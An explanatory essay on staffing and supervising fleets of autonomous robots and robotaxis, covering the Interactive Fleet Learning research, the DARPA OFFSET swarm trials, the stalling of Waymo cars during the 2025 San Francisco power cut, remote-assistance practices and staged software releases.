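A million robots that each need two minutes of help an hour would keep about 33,000 people constantly busy. If operators are busy only 70% of the time, about 48,000 need to be on duty at once. If the robots run day and night and the operators work 40-hour weeks, the company has to employ about 200,000 people, or one for every five robots. Operators in a pool this large could be busy more than 70% of the time without long queues, but they would get more tired.

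If the staff stays fixed, the help each robot needs must fall in proportion as the fleet grows. At the original rate, a thousand robots create about 33 people's worth of work. The same staff could handle a million robots only if each made no more than one two-minute call every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks of continuous operation.

A larger fleet also gathers more experience, which should reduce the help each robot needs. But the total amount of help still rises unless the help per robot at least halves each time the fleet doubles. If learning cuts it by only 30% per doubling, the total rises by 40%, because 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Growing from a thousand robots to a million takes about ten doublings, so the total would rise almost thirtyfold.

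The remaining calls may also take longer. Bainbridge observed that automation in industrial plants tends to leave people with the hard cases. If calls become ten times rarer but each takes three times as long, the total work falls by 70% rather than 90%. A company therefore cannot predict its staffing needs from the number of calls alone.

### Interactive Fleet Learning

When a company uses its operators' help to train its robots, it has to decide which robots to help and how many people to employ. Hoque and colleagues formalised this problem as Interactive Fleet Learning. In this framework, the robots in a fleet use the same policy in separate places, whereas those in a swarm coordinate towards a common goal in a shared space (Robohub, *Interactive fleet learning*, 2023). Robots in a fleet call for help themselves, because people cannot effectively watch many robots at once and get tired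 if they try.

The model has *N* robots and a much smaller number *M* of people. All the robots have the same possible states and actions and follow one shared policy. Some states are faults from which a robot can't continue, for instance because it is stuck at the side of the road. A person can steer a robot for a while or, if it is in a fault state, perform a "hard reset" that returns it to a starting state. The shared policy then learns by imitating what people did while steering, but not from hard resets, which a robot can't perform itself.

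At each time step, an allocation policy ω decides who helps which robot. Its output is a table with a row for each robot and a column for each person, containing a 1 where that person helps that robot and a 0 everywhere else. Each person can help at most one robot, and each robot can have at most one helper. The aim is to maximise the return on human effort:

ROHE = E[(*M*/*N*) · total reward / (1 + total human time)]

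E means the average over possible runs, and the 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. The factor *M*/*N* adjusts for the numbers of people and robots.

Suppose ten people support 100 delivery robots, and each completed delivery earns a reward of 1. One allocation policy produces 6,000 deliveries with 2,999 minutes of help, for a return of 0.1 × 6,000/3,000 = 0.2. Another produces 5,400 deliveries with 1,799 minutes of help, for a return of 0.3. The second policy makes better use of people's time but completes 600 fewer deliveries. If those missing deliveries ended in collisions, most people would prefer the first policy. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising faults as an alternative objective where safety is critical. A company operating robots on public streets would need a similar objective.

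### Choosing which robot to help

Hoque and colleagues propose a family of allocation rules called Fleet-DAgger. Each rule gives every robot a priority score and sends available people to the robots with the highest scores. Once a person starts helping a robot, she must stay for a minimum time, which keeps her from switching too often between robots. She stays longer if the robot still has high priority. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is available.

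Their preferred rule, C.U.R., considers constraint violations, uncertainty and risk, in that order:

1. Robots in a fault state come first, since they can do nothing until somebody resets them.
2. Robots that are uncertain what to do come next. The rule estimates uncertainty by training several neural networks on different parts of the data and measuring how much their outputs disagree.
3. Robots at risk of a fault come last. A separate network, trained on earlier faults, estimates this risk.

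At first, however, the rule gives no priority to robots in a fault state. Resetting a robot with a poor policy mostly gives it a chance to fail again, so people instead steer fewer robots and produce training data. This makes sense in a simulation, but on a street it could leave stranded robots blocking the pavement.

Good allocation makes better use of people's time only for problems that the scores detect. The delivery robot that learned about red brick instead of white canes might be confident on grey paving. If its estimated risk were also low, its score would be zero and it would get no human help.

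### A hundred simulated robots

The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors over 10,000 time steps. The supervisors were trained algorithms rather than people. The three tasks were walking with a humanoid robot, walking with a four-legged ANYmal robot, and manipulating a cube with a robot hand. Falling over or dropping the cube counted as a fault, and a reset took five steps.

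C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other allocation rules in all three environments and achieved up to 8.8 times their return on human effort. The return also rose over time, which means the policy improved faster than human effort accumulated.

Hoque and colleagues then ran the learned policies for another 10,000 steps, during which the supervisors could reset robots but not steer them. They compared C.U.R. with two alternatives trained with about the same amount of supervisor time. One had received all its demonstrations in advance, and the other had assigned help at random. The table lists successes first, then resets.

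| Task | Demonstrations in advance | Random help | C.U.R. | Supervisor's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0 / 11,925 | 746 / 340 | 771 / 289 | 894 / 115 |
| ANYmal | 33 / 1,134 | 207 / 232 | 257 / 64 | 293 / 1 |
| Robot hand | 70 / 523 | 7,360 / 2,954 | 6,033 / 2,344 | 21,609 / 1,202 |

Most of the improvement came from helping robots while they worked. Which robot got help mattered less to the final policy. Random help produced more successes than C.U.R. with the robot hand, but C.U.R. needed fewer resets in all three tasks, which may matter more for robots on a street than a small difference in successes.

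These figures also show how much learning could raise fan-out. The humanoids trained only on advance demonstrations needed a reset about every 79 steps, while those trained with C.U.R. went about 3,450 steps between resets. If each reset takes five steps, the simple formula gives a fan-out of about 17 for the first group and 690 for the second. But if somebody needed 500 steps to get a fallen humanoid back on its feet, the second group's fan-out would drop to about 8, so a fleet that rarely needs help could still require many people.

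Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors. With one supervisor for 100 robots, the walking robots failed faster than it could reset them, so it did nothing but resets. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort, and 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25 did. A company that plans to need few operators eventually may therefore need many more at the start, so that they have time to teach the robots as well as reset them.

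### Real arms and different teachers

In the much smaller physical experiment, four robot arms in two laboratories pushed cubes towards targets while two people helped over the internet. Each arm chose between four directions of push, and the experiment involved 12,000 pushes in total. C.U.R. again did best on successes, resets, idle time and return on human effort, but only by a small margin.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that the margin was small because risk was harder to estimate from camera images and the human helpers were less consistent than the simulated supervisors. If a cube can reach its target equally well by going left or up first, a person may choose either. The robot then learns from conflicting examples and becomes uncertain, even though it doesn't need help.

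*Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets* (Hoque, 2024) presents a later algorithm, Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning, as a way for a fleet to learn from people with different preferences and levels of skill. The dissertation also describes IntervenGen, a system that can generate 1,000 or more artificial interventions from ten human ones, which could considerably reduce the work of teaching. But if all ten human interventions came from the same pavement outside an eye clinic, the generated ones might only repeat the coincidence that misled the robot.

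The original model also favours a high fan-out by assuming that communication is instantaneous and that people know exactly what is happening to every robot, switch between robots without delay and take the same time for every reset. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and the evidence on human supervision suggests that perfect awareness is the least realistic assumption. Their results support using interventions to reduce the need for help, but they don't establish that one person can safely supervise ten delivery robots, let alone hundreds.

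### One commander and a swarm

OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tested swarms of real vehicles in mock towns at military training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report on one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

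The swarm of small flying drones and ground vehicles had to search the town, find simulated targets and deal with simulated enemies that could disable vehicles. A commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and icons for the vehicles. Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system and been on the project since 2017, so they were far more experienced than most operators would be.

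The researchers collected data during twelve shifts. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks used these measurements to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) showed overload. The table compares five shifts and labels the two commanders A and B.

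| Shift | Commander | Vehicles | Average workload | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | A | 26 simulated | 51.9 | 9.5% |
| 14 November | A | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 43.1 | 0.5% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | A | 31 real | 41.7 | 0% |
| 16 November | B | 91 real, 30 simulated | 50.5 | 7.7% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | B | 27 real | 48.4 | 2.3% |

Workload did not depend closely on the number of vehicles. Commander A's average workload was lower with about 90 real vehicles than with 26 simulated ones, and commander B's was only about two points higher with 91 real vehicles than with 27. The shifts also differed in other ways. Distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when 16% of the estimates showed overload and the commander reported very high stress.

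The longest period of overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, occurred on 17 November while the communications network was failing. The team had switched to only 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue orders despite continuing system faults. A fan-out based on normal operation could therefore be far too high when the system malfunctions.

The 3% figure makes the workload estimates look more certain than they are. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which is probably one of the main demands of the job. Instead, they used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft, which may have made the estimates too low. They also filled in missing speech and noise data. Stress probably made some estimates too high, because the algorithm counted a faster heartbeat as physical work.

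A bigger problem for estimating fan-out is that a commander with a low workload may still perform poorly, and the study did not compare how well a commander carried out the same mission with different numbers of vehicles. The figure of 100 also includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once, and the count reached 103 after the team added simulated ones. The 103 vehicles were not all active at once, partly because simulated enemies disabled many soon after launch.

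The commander also had help looking after the swarm. Safety spotters stood in the field, other people changed the drones' batteries, and someone walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. Similarly, a delivery company that counted only its remote operators would leave out the staff who collect stranded robots.

### Actions or plans

The commanders could handle so many vehicles because they mostly controlled groups. Before a mission, the team prepared a plan of tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, and divided it into phases. The commander signaled the start of each phase. Software could choose suitable vehicles for a tactic, and the vehicles planned their own routes and flew back when their batteries ran low. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and adjusts it slightly.

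The opening plan on 16 November contained eight tactics, each assigned to several vehicles, so the commander at first had to track eight group assignments rather than dozens of separate routes.

Controlling individual vehicles was much harder. The software sometimes assigned a mixture of real and simulated vehicles to a task. During one early shift, commander A had to select only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. One commander called selecting vehicles individually "not only tedious, but error prone", and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. Blocked vehicles also needed attention when they could not find a way out themselves.

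The amount of work thus depends partly on the number of groups and partly on the number of individual problems. Suppose a commander has 100 robots in eight groups. Each hour, every group needs three minutes of decisions, and every robot has individual problems that take 18 seconds to handle. The total is 24 + 30 = 54 minutes, which just fits into the hour. With 200 robots in the same eight groups, it rises to 24 + 60 = 84 minutes. Group plans let one person direct more robots, but a larger swarm still produces more problems that the plans do not cover.

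They also change what the person controls. The OFFSET commanders were in the loop when a phase of the plan began, because the vehicles waited for their signal. They were on the loop during a tactic, because they could stop it. They had little control over how an individual vehicle moved between buildings. They also had no live video, because the team had found in earlier exercises that poor images and limited bandwidth made it of little use outdoors.

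The map was also sometimes out of date. Commander A said they were "flying blind" when a network problem delayed position reports by at least half a minute while the team kept sending out vehicles.

For a delivery company, group control would work well for decisions that apply to many robots at once. An operator could tell 60 robots to stay out of a square until a parade has passed, and she would understand the order and its likely effects. But the order would not control how closely a robot passes someone with a white cane while detouring around the square. If nobody else watches for that, the company has to rely on the policy, its tests and automatic limits such as a minimum passing distance.

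Group control can give a person meaningful control over where and when robots work without giving them control over each encounter. It also makes a wrong order more serious, because the order affects the whole group. Commander A said that anxiety was high at the start of a mission because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences".

Adding operators helps less with a swarm than with separate delivery robots. In the last shift at Fort Campbell, both commanders worked at once and divided the town between them, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area and 50 simulated ones added later. Commander A reported a lower workload than usual, but commander B reported a higher one, partly because the two had to warn each other about orders that might conflict. Ten people answering calls from separate delivery robots would rarely need to give each other such warnings.

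### Adjusting the number of robots

The OFFSET vehicles carried out prepared tactics, so the study did not test whether a commander could keep up with a policy that changed through learning. If an update made delivery robots ask for help less often, their operator would seem able to supervise more of them, even if the robots had only become overconfident.

A company could also apply moderated autonomy to the number of robots each operator supervises. It might start each new policy with ten robots per operator, add more as the evidence allows, and return to ten if waits become too long or reviewers find failures that the robots did not report.

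The company could measure fairly quickly how often the robots call for help. A hundred independent calls would give the rate to within about 20%, and 21 robots that each call once an hour would produce them in about five hours. Finding out whether robots fail without calling takes much longer. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 10,000 hours of operation, the company would need about 30,000 hours without such a failure. That would take 21 robots two months of continuous operation, and somebody would have to be able to recognise the failures.

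The company will therefore know that an operator has spare time long before it knows whether her robots call for help when they should. Until then, she could use that time to review trips on which no robot called. An operator who is busy 70% of the time has 18 minutes an hour for this, though calls would often interrupt her.

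## What happens when many robots need help or change together

An operator has 18 spare minutes an hour only if her robots need help at different times. A power cut, a snowfall or a faulty update can make many of them need her at once. Suppose ten operators share 210 robots, which normally wait about nine seconds for help, and half the robots call in the same minute. At two minutes each, those 105 calls take the operators 21 minutes to clear, and the average robot waits nearly ten minutes. If robots return to their usual one call an hour once they are moving, some will join the queue again, and it will last about 40 minutes.

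The queue may never clear if the cause persists. In a city without traffic lights, a robot that gets help at one crossing soon reaches another. Suppose each robot calls again after ten minutes of driving. Ten operators can together take five calls a minute, so they can keep only 50 robots moving. The other 160 stand where they stopped, and the company could take them off the streets with almost no loss of deliveries.

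### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the local electricity company, PG&E, cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 driverless taxis in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Many of the taxis stopped at junctions and stayed there.

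Waymo explained what had happened three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, the workers fell behind, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

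Accounts differ on how many cars stalled. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that over 1,500 robotaxis did, which would be almost twice the local fleet. The Voice of San Francisco instead reports almost 1,600 stoppages. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, adds that each stoppage lasted two minutes or more. The SFCTA's figure therefore probably counts stops rather than cars, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

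The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars in person. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline, which officials were using to report blocked roads.

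Outside experts found the company's explanation plausible. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Fortune (2025) the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". But Waymo has not released the figures needed to determine how much of the disruption the requests caused. In January it told California's utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In March it declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

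A rough calculation suggests that a single round of short requests would not have caused the delays. Waymo says a remote worker usually spends only seconds on a request, and by February it had about 70 workers on duty at a time. If all 800 local cars had asked once, at 30 seconds each, 70 workers could have answered them in under six minutes. There must have been repeated requests, longer requests than usual, or fewer workers available. Some cars may also have been stuck in ordinary traffic.

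Waymo's main remedy was an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". At a city hearing in March, its representatives said they had also improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had added (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). SFCTA adds that the company now trains its hotline staff more and ranks operational problems by priority.

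The update lets the cars act alone in more situations. The evidence for it is limited, because a remote worker confirmed some of the 7,000 crossings made without a failure, and all of them took place on one day in one city. If the crossings had been independent and the cars had made them all without help, they would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail less than once in about 2,300 crossings.

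A long queue strengthens the case for acting alone, because the act-or-ask rule counts the wait as part of the loss from asking. If a failed crossing is a loss of 100, increasing the loss from asking from 2 to 10 lowers the required success rate from 98% to 90%. A car that succeeds 95% of the time should then ask on a normal day but cross alone during a power cut. This result is uncomfortable, because the car would take a greater risk due to a staff shortage, but it depends on the assumption that the car has to cross. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves, which avoids both the queue and the risky crossings.

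An update for power cuts also doesn't prevent failures with other shared causes. On 4 July 2026, for example, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026).

### What remote staff may do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they help their driverless vehicles remotely. The replies, including *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), give the most detailed public account of what remote staff may do.

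| Company | What remote staff may do | Whether they may drive |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice when a lorry asks | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop in unusual conditions | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
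| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short distance, lock or unlock doors, restart systems | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | No, though a tool can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph; Waymo had used it only in training |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No |

The companies emphasise that the driving software remains in charge and can reject bad advice. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on the companies' replies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questions whether this always works. The report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. So remote workers' advice can matter a good deal even when they cannot steer the car.

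Only Waymo disclosed how many remote staff it has on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This average is not the operating ratio, because some cars are always parked and each worker handles only the kinds of request she has trained for. Waymo treats the operating ratio as confidential, and all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Without knowing how often that happens, outsiders can't tell whether one worker can comfortably support 43 cars.

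The February figures are also out of date. In October 2026, Stumpf reported a fleet of roughly 4,000 and described the planned expansion in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), citing the news site Semafor. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 remote staff on duty. Waymo expects to need proportionately fewer because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. That is reasonable for ordinary days, but if a company bases its staffing on them, better software leaves it with fewer people per car when an earthquake causes thousands of cars to request help at once.

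### When one update changes every robot

Robots that share a policy can also fail together because of what they have learned. According to its reply to Markey, Motional turns plans that remote staff have reviewed into training data and shares the lessons across the fleet. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. The company presents this as progress, and it probably is, although the share would also fall if other kinds of session had become more common.

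When robots share a policy, a single approval or mistake can affect the whole fleet. Jacobs reports that earlier in the month of the power cut, Waymo had issued a software recall because some of its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. When a human driver does this, the police can deal with that driver. When the fault is in shared software, any car running it may do the same in similar circumstances, even though each incident looks isolated to the person who sees it. A single update can also correct every car, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time.

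Average safety figures do not show whether failures happen at the same time. A fleet in which one robot blocks a road every day has the same yearly total of blockages as a fleet in which 365 robots block roads on one evening. The first is a nuisance, but the second could stop ambulances across a city.

Companies can limit the damage with a staged release, in which a few robots get an update first and the others get it only if those do well. If something goes wrong, the company can roll the robots back to the previous version. Suppose an update causes one dangerous fault per 1,000 hours of driving, and the company notices the first fault immediately but needs 12 hours to understand it and restore the old version. If 1,000 robots are driving with the update, about 12 more faults occur in that time. If only ten are, the expected number is 0.12, although the first fault may still harm someone.

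Rolling out a change in stages takes time. Ten robots would have to drive for 300 hours each without a fault to show with 95% confidence that faults are rarer than one in 1,000 hours. If a city has only one large power cut a year, a four-week trial has about a 7% chance of including it, so the company would have to simulate a power cut or recreate one on a test track.

Rollback works only if the company has kept the old version, can reach every robot by radio, and still considers the old version safe. If the older software also passed school buses, going back to it would not fix that problem. Restarting a thousand robots in traffic at once could also block the streets, so the company may have to roll back in stages too.

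A limit on the rate of change helps with faults that take longer to appear. If no more than 10% of the fleet may change version on any day, a fault found after three days has reached at most 30% of the robots. But an urgent correction would take ten days to reach the whole fleet, so a company would need an exception for emergencies, when engineers are also rushed and most likely to make a new mistake. While a change is spreading, operators have to supervise two versions with different weaknesses.

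None of these measures covers everything that robots share. A server, a map or a radio network can fail for the whole fleet without any update. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China, at about the same time, and some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes. This account comes from *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), published on a website about curiosities. The article cites the city's traffic police but gives no confirmed cause, so it is unclear whether a staged release would have helped.

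### When acceptable robots get in each other's way

Robots can also cause harm together even when each one is working properly. During the San Francisco power cut, six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car might then require moving another first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

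Waymo's reply to Markey describes such a system, in which each request goes to an available worker with the right training, who handles it and then returns to a general pool. Seven cars in the same jam could therefore reach seven different workers. Each worker could give sensible advice about one car without learning that it was waiting for another car, whose request a different worker was handling.

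The same thing can happen on a pavement. Suppose delivery robots 60 centimetres wide use a pavement two metres wide. One robot waiting outside a restaurant leaves 1.4 metres, enough for a wheelchair. If a second robot stops beside it, only 80 centimetres remain, too little for many wheelchairs. Two operators, each looking at one robot, might both approve the stops, and a reviewer who checked every stop that day might find no bad decisions. Somebody has to measure the space left on the pavement to find the problem.

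Staged release can miss such problems because they appear only when many robots behave the same way. Suppose an update teaches robots to avoid a crowded square by using an alley that can take 20 robots an hour. In a trial with ten robots, the alley stays clear and deliveries speed up. When the company gives the same update to all 200 robots in the district, they fill the alley. To catch this beforehand, the company would need to simulate the full fleet, or update the robots gradually while measuring street crowding as well as each robot's performance.

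### Supervising the population

These cases favour supervising the fleet as a whole. People would set rules for where robots may go and how they share space, limit how many may operate, and set conditions for releasing new versions. The robots' control policy would handle individual encounters within those limits, with help from remote staff when a robot requests it.

A quota can take simultaneous calls into account. If *M* operators spend *S* minutes on each call, a share *f* of the robots may call at once, and the company wants to clear the queue within *T* minutes, the largest acceptable fleet is

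*N* = *M*·*T*/(*f*·*S*)

Ten operators handling two-minute calls can clear 25 calls within a five-minute limit. How many robots they can support depends on how many call at once.

| Share of robots that call at once | Largest fleet for ten operators |
|---|---|
| 5% | 500 |
| 10% | 250 |
| 25% | 100 |
| 50% | 50 |

A company can measure the length of calls within days, but it can only guess at *f* for an event that has never happened. It could raise *M* by keeping extra staff on call, or lower *N* as soon as a power cut begins. Zoox said in its reply to Markey that it does something similar, monitoring how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, making fewer robotaxis available, bringing in more staff or transferring work to another centre.

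Regulators could instead fix the ratio of operators to robots. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. At that ratio, ten operators would have 30 robots and could help them all in six minutes if every robot called at once. This is very safe against a surge but expensive, and a company would need just as many operators even if its robots rarely needed help. Requiring companies to clear a simulated surge within a set time would address the danger more directly. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Markey has asked the same regulator to investigate the industry's remote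 helpers, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Rules about where robots can go can come from people who know more about an emergency than the company does. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices so that its cars would stay away from emergency scenes. KQED reports that Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the March hearing. The connection could redirect hundreds of cars without anyone calling about each one, but a wrong notice would also affect them all.

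People outside the company need a way to reach someone who can act on the whole fleet. During the power cut, San Francisco's mayor could not get through to Waymo at first. He eventually wrote to one of its chief executives demanding that the company stop its service in the city, and it did, according to GSMinfo. This decision about the fleet worked after dozens of calls about individual cars had not, but it should not have depended on the mayor knowing whom to write to. A California law, AB 1777, gave operators of driverless vehicles until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.

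### Whether a person is still in the loop

One objection is that this is no longer human-in-the-loop control. A robot that passes someone with a white cane does not wait for the person who set the fleet's quota, and that person may never hear about the encounter. Zoox says its remote staff are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. A car that is confident but wrong doesn't request help, so no person is in the loop.

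The objection is correct about encounters. Cities have long governed human traffic through speed limits and road closures, but each car under those rules also has a driver who can judge the situation and answer for it. A quota doesn't replace the driver's judgment and accountability, and automatic limits and reviews of unassisted trips can replace only part of them.

This gap matters more when a person could have helped. Remote supervision adds little when a danger develops in a second or two, but when a car has been blocking an ambulance for several minutes, a person's judgement is valuable and there is time to use it. Population-level supervision makes such help more reliable if the quota keeps enough staff free to answer.

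People can also be in the loop for decisions about the whole fleet. A company can require a named person's approval before an update goes from ten robots to a hundred, and it can keep robots parked after a power cut until someone decides that the streets are ready. Both steps wait for a person, so they meet the strict definition. The company can then truthfully say that people are in the loop for releases and restarts, but not for driving.

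As with the loss in the act-or-ask rule, the company should not set the quota alone, because residents suffer most of the harm when too many robots stop at once. But a city can't judge a quota without knowing how many people are available to help, and at the March hearing Waymo declined to give San Francisco its ratio of remote staff to cars.
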